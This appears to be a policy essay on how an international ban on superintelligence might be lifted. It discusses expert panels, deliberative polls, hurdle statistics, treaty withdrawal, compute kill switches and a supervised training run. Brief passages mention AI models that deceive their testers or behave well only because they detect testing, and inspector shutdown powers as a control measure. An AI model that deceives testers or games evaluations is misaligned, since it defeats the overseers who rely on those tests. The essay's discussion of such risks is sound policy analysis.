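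The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced systems, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders and Casar's summary describes no way to lift the permanent ban, though a later Congress could repeal the whole law. The pause would end once the new agency was ready to review models, without requiring any finding about safety.

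The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the meantime, companies in several countries build stronger systems slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says in Axios' *First look* that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as a cautious decade that keeps the whole process reversible. PauseAI is prepared for the answer on superintelligence to be "never", whereas this plan assumes that people will build it eventually.

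### Turning scientific consensus into a test

A government that wants to know whether scientists agree must first decide which scientists to ask. The campaigner Holly Elmore argues that nearly everyone who understands frontier AI works for the industry or depends on it. Peer review is so slow that academic papers generally cover models at least a year old. She expects a pause to help, because independent researchers could study models that were no longer changing every few months.

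Even during a ban, some people would have a financial interest in whether it ended. A former employee who still held shares in an AI company could become very rich, and an inspector could lose their job. Negotiators might, for example, have national academies nominate qualified people and then draw a panel of 100 from them by lot. The panel would exclude anyone who had taken money from an AI developer or the inspectorate in the past five years, or who still held shares in a developer. This would rule out many people with practical experience of large training runs, so the panel should take evidence from them without giving them a vote.

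The panel also needs a precise question. If asked "Is it safe?", experts could each apply their own standard, so it would be better to ask for the chance that a specific proposed step leads to a permanent loss of control. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. They add that other industries take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%. That would suggest a limit of 0.1% or lower on the risk from any proposed step.

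Suppose the ban could end if 80 of the 100 panellists put the risk below 0.1%. If those 80 said 0.01% and the other 20 said 20%, the proposal would pass even though the average estimate was 4%, forty times the limit. The rules therefore also have to take the minority's estimates into account. The panel could publish every estimate with its reasons, answer each objection in writing, and vote again a year later. If the 20 doubters had not changed their estimates after reading the answers, governments should take that as a sign that the consensus was not broad.

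**What evidence should count.** MIRI's condition of a years-long track record is a good start because researchers can't produce one in a hurry. To make the record checkable, they could predict in writing how a permitted model would behave before anyone trained it, and an independent team could then test the predictions. But a clean record supports only a limited claim. If a method succeeds in all of n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, all on models weaker than the one in question. Researchers would also need a theory that explained why the method should keep working on stronger models.

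If a secret project that broke the ban produced evidence that superintelligence was safe, accepting it would reward the violation, but ignoring evidence of danger from the same project would be foolish. One solution is to accept evidence of danger from any source, but evidence of safety only from lawful, published work that other teams have repeated.

The panel should be equally careful with research by AI systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be aligned or easy to control, so relying on them to solve alignment would be risky. Human panellists would need to be able to check an AI-written proof or experiment independently of the system that produced it.

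### Polls and informed consent

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February 2026, while 19% thought the pace was about right. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a share of 64% in an October poll. That month, more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

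Support for stopping altogether is lower and depends on the question. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered respondents four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In a YouGov poll (2026), 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

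The Future of Life Institute's poll shows how loosely people can use such figures. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Hardin's press release, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But a summary by the institute gives 64% as the share who want an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Both reports may be correct if two questions got the same result, but they describe different policies.

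Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, thirteen days before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, so the poll's respondents can only have judged a description of it.

An ordinary poll measures what people think when somebody calls, but consent requires more. A patient consenting to an operation, for example, has to understand the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and be free to refuse. A deliberative poll comes closer to this standard. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, participants rate a set of proposals from 0 to 10, then receive balanced briefing papers. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question a panel of experts, and rate the proposals again. Organisers have run more than 150 deliberative polls in 50 countries.

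Several groups have already tried deliberation on AI:

- In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organisers compared them with control groups who had not taken part.
- In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 people chosen by lot made 20 proposals on privacy, transparency and human control, as EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes.
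- In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

These exercises show that ordinary people will give up their weekends to work through technical material. But all three dealt with everyday uses of AI, where a bad decision does limited harm and a council can reverse it.

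Deliberation on AI also tends to make people more favourable to it. In a controlled experiment described in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive of specific uses of AI in decisions after learning about them. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, cites earlier findings that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI. It analyses a poll that Stanford ran with Meta, an AI developer, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta's involvement does not make the results wrong, but a developer should not co-organise a vote on whether developers may build superintelligence.

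The size of an assembly also matters, because the margin of error for a random sample of n people is about 98/√n percentage points. That is 15 points for an assembly of 40, 7 for one of 202 and 4.4 for one of 500. An assembly of 40 can write good recommendations, but its votes are poor evidence of what a whole country would decide. Random selection also stops producing a representative sample if most people decline. The Swiss organisers started with 7,000 random addresses, according to the EPFL AI Center, and surveyed 734 people. If those 734 all came from the list, only about one in ten took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest.

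A test of "strong public buy-in" could, for example, ask 500 people in each of twelve countries to deliberate on the proposal. It would require at least 60% support in at least nine of those countries, both at the end of the deliberation and a year later. With a margin of error of 4.4 points, 60% support in the sample would mean that support after deliberation almost certainly exceeds half. Participants could also take a short test on the main risk and the best argument on each side. Even this falls short of medical consent, because people who voted no would face the same danger as everyone else.

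### An illustrative sequence

No group has proposed the timetable below. The last column separates what comes from the proposals or existing practice from what is illustration.

| Stage | Months | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 | A review conference, the council or 40 member governments ask to reopen the ban | Conferences from the MIRI draft; the right to ask is illustration |
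| Scientific assessment | 24 | The panel publishes its findings and answers critics | Consensus condition from the Statement and MIRI; panel and duration are illustration |
| Public deliberation | 12 | 500 people deliberate in each of twelve countries | Method from deliberative polls; numbers are illustration |
| Cooling-off | 12 | Nobody may change the proposal; the panel and the public vote again | Illustration |
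| National votes | 12 | Parliaments or voters decide in each country | Illustration |
| Treaty vote | 3 | The council and two-thirds of member governments must agree | Council consensus from the MIRI draft; the rest is illustration |
| Supervised first step | 24 | One training run at a jointly controlled site, followed by tests | Monitored project from MIRI; size and time limit are illustration |

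The first new run could start after five and a half years, and governments would have test results two years after that.

The request that starts the process should describe one specific step, including the size of the run, its location and who would be in charge, because experts can say something useful about the risk of a particular run, while nobody can estimate the risk of "lifting the ban". After a failed attempt, supporters would have to wait three years before trying again.

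During the public stage, people would say separately whether the evidence of safety was good enough and whether they wanted the technology at all. Combining the two questions would hide the view of anyone who reasonably believed that a superintelligence would obey its makers but still didn't want those makers to have it.

The cooling-off year is there because people may regret a decision made in excitement, perhaps after news of a medical breakthrough. It also gives researchers more time to find a flaw in the assessment. If they find one, the proposal goes back to the panel.

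For the first step, governments might allow a single run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the prohibition threshold. Ten thousand H100s could finish that in three and a half days at 50% utilisation, but using 1,000 for 35 days would be wiser because inspectors would have time to notice anything odd. American, Chinese and other inspectors could each cut the power without asking the others, and would do so if the model showed abilities well beyond the forecast, if it tried to deceive its testers, or if anyone blocked an inspector's access. The trained model would have to stay in the building permanently.

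*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance for officials who may have to act quickly, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Both would work here. Citizens could help decide when inspectors must stop a training run, and a new group of citizens could check afterwards whether the inspectors had followed the rules.

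Permission for larger training runs would expire after two years unless governments voted to continue it. If it expired, the limit would return to 10²⁴ FLOP without a vote to restore the ban.

### Fixed dates, conditions and the burden of proof

A fixed end date like 2040 prevents anyone from extending the ban by stalling and lets companies and governments plan. But alignment research may not be ready by then, and everybody would prepare to start racing on the same day. Scher and colleagues argue for being ready to halt for a long time, potentially decades, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Leaders can end a long halt early if research goes well, whereas extending a short one takes a new agreement.

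Conditions follow the evidence more closely than dates do, but supporters of the ban can delay checking whether they have been met. The illustrative sequence therefore sets dates for the review and uses conditions to decide its result. The panel must report within two years, whatever it concludes, and the vote takes place on a set day.

If the evidence is evenly balanced, the ban should stay, because lifting it is the mistake that governments might not be able to undo. Repeated reviews are risky for the same reason, since opponents of the ban need to win only one of them.

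Requiring proposals to pass several separate hurdles helps with this. Suppose a safe proposal has an 80% chance of passing each hurdle and a dangerous one has a 20% chance, and that mistakes at one hurdle are unrelated to mistakes at the others.

| Hurdles | Safe proposal passes one round | Dangerous proposal passes one round | Safe proposal passes within five rounds | Dangerous proposal passes within five rounds |
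|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 99% | 18% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.16% | 93% | 0.8% |

With a single hurdle, five reviews would be more likely than not to approve something dangerous. With four hurdles, the risk falls below 1%, and a safe proposal still has a 93% chance of eventually being approved. In practice the mistakes would be related, because citizens and parliaments would all read the same scientific assessment. If the panel were badly wrong, the later hurdles would add much less protection than the table shows. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for a second assessment by people who had no contact with the panel.

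### Money and AI-generated persuasion

AI companies would have a great deal to gain from a decision to lift the ban. Seventy-four per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, so visible corporate money could discredit the result whichever way it went. Governments could forbid anyone who owns registered chips from paying for advertising, research grants or political campaigns connected with the review. They would have to apply the same disclosure rules to wealthy opponents of AI as to the companies. These rules would not keep out all corporate money, because a company can fund a university for years before anyone calls a review.

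AI-generated persuasion is cheaper and harder to trace. Existing models would stay legal under the MIRI draft, and at $10 per million tokens someone could use one to write ten million personalised messages of 500 tokens each for $50,000. In-person deliberation is a fairly good defence, because participants spend days with human experts and each other. Organisers could ask participants to leave their phones outside, and could have people rather than AI write and check the briefing papers.

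Some organisers will want AI to translate, summarise or moderate the discussions, which would let far more people take part. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. Elmore asks whether even leaders can consult AI systems without compromising their own judgement. A slightly slanted summary would do more damage here than on most subjects, so it would be safer to pay human translators and accept a smaller assembly.

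### Unfree countries and countries without a seat

Any ban that works has to include China, whose citizens have no free national vote. Negotiators can't fix that, but they can learn something about Chinese opinion from an old survey method in which each person tosses a coin in private. People who get heads answer truthfully, and people who get tails say yes. If 70% of everyone surveyed says yes, about 50 points come from people who got tails. The other 20 come from the half who answered truthfully, so true support is about 40%. Officials can't tell whether any individual's yes was sincere. The method doubles the margin of error, and it can't correct for the effect of censored news on people's opinions.

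It would be more honest to record Beijing's vote as a government's decision and to publish any survey beside it. Elmore accepts something similar when she writes that democratic powers would provide the oversight and deal with other powers through diplomacy. She considers even a treaty between the United States and China better than private companies racing.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which the hunters do best if they all wait for the stag, but each will chase a hare unless he is assured that the others will stay. They argue that evaluators who work for the companies can't give a rival government that assurance, so somebody credible to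 all sides has to watch. The same reasoning supports a joint first step, because neither government would have to fear that the other had used the end of the ban to get ahead.

A world assembly could not make the United States or China obey it, but it could give a voice to people in the many countries without a council seat. Under Article XIV, those countries would have to accept whatever the council decided, although a loss of control would endanger them just as much. Requiring two-thirds of member governments to approve any change would give those countries some power. Negotiators might also want the approving governments to represent two-thirds of the world's people, but India and China together have just over a third, so they could then jointly block any change. Each extra requirement makes the ban harder to lift, and giving all 190 or so countries a veto would probably make it permanent.

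Much of this depends on institutions that would have to be set up before they are needed. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI and society for the UK, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance. *Democratic AI is Possible (2024)* offers a framework of "democracy levels" that outside reviewers could use to grade how democratic the decision was.

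### Leaving the treaty instead

A government that did not want to wait five and a half years for a vote could leave. Article XV of the MIRI draft lets any member withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording comes from earlier treaties, and each government decides for itself whether the condition is met. The notice period is longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the same as in the Outer Space Treaty.

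The draft's terms are meant to make leaving unattractive. During the 12 months, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After that, other countries could still attack it under Article XII. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are difficult to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

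These terms might hold back a small country, but the United States or China is unlikely to give up its chips to comply with a treaty it is leaving. If either of them left, the other would probably follow, and the ban would end without any assessment or vote.

The drafters mention stronger options. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Governments could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. *AI 2040* includes a similar idea, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Such a switch would make withdrawal much less useful, but it would also let a hacker or a reckless leader turn off everything running on a rival's chips, including hospitals' AI systems.

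An easier improvement would be to make the notice period for leaving as long as the reopening process. If both took five and a half years, a government could not save time by leaving instead of waiting for the vote. It could still break its word, but everyone would see it doing so.

### Can anyone show safety without building the system?

Critics of reopening rules can point out that the rules require proof that developers can't get while the ban forbids them from building the system. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can gather evidence by flying a prototype.

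Part of the process would be to raise the limit in small steps. The largest runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the prohibition threshold. If each step allowed three times as much computation as the last, returning to that level would take six steps, or 12 years at two years per step. Until then, developers using the old methods would be training at scales already reached before the ban, so testers could compare each new model with a pre-ban one. The first step, to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would allow less computation than DeepSeek-R1 used, and would mainly test whether the inspectors and the off switches worked.

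Each step beyond that level would be untried. Researchers would have to predict the next model's abilities and behaviour before training it, and a wrong prediction would stop the process. This is a sensible way to handle dangers that grow gradually, but it would not catch a model that behaved well only because it was still too weak to gain from behaving badly, or because it had detected that it was being tested.

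The objection is therefore right that small steps can never provide a guarantee, but they could give people willing to accept a low risk a good deal of relevant evidence. The last step would still depend on a theory that nobody had tested at full scale. The public as well as experts should decide whether to take that step, because the decision depends on how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits.

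### Would the ban become permanent?

The other serious objection is that so many hurdles would make the ban permanent, as the three-quarters rule has done for the ban on commercial whaling. The hurdle calculation gives this some support. A safe proposal facing four hurdles would have a 65% chance of passing within two rounds, and those rounds would take 14 years, including a three-year wait between them. Five rounds would take about 40 years, which is a long time to go without any cures that superintelligence might bring.

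Supporters of a ban reply that much of the benefit can be had without superintelligence. The MIRI draft allows specialised AI, and the Statement's organisers want controllable tools for health, energy and education. This reduces the loss from waiting but does not remove it, because no one knows what a safe superintelligence could do that specialised tools could not.

Good rules can at least keep neglect or bad faith from prolonging the ban. If the panel missed its deadline, the academies could appoint a new panel. If a proposal failed at one stage, its supporters could correct the problem and resume from that stage. Any government that voted no would have to publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind. This would make it harder for a government to keep adding demands while pretending to negotiate in good faith.

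Under the consensus rule, either Washington or Beijing could still keep the ban in place indefinitely by itself. Negotiators could let a very large majority, say four-fifths of member governments, override a single council member. But a superpower that lost such a vote might decide that the treaty no longer protected it and withhold the inspectors and chips needed for the supervised first step. Accepting the veto and the resulting delay would be safer for the first few reviews.
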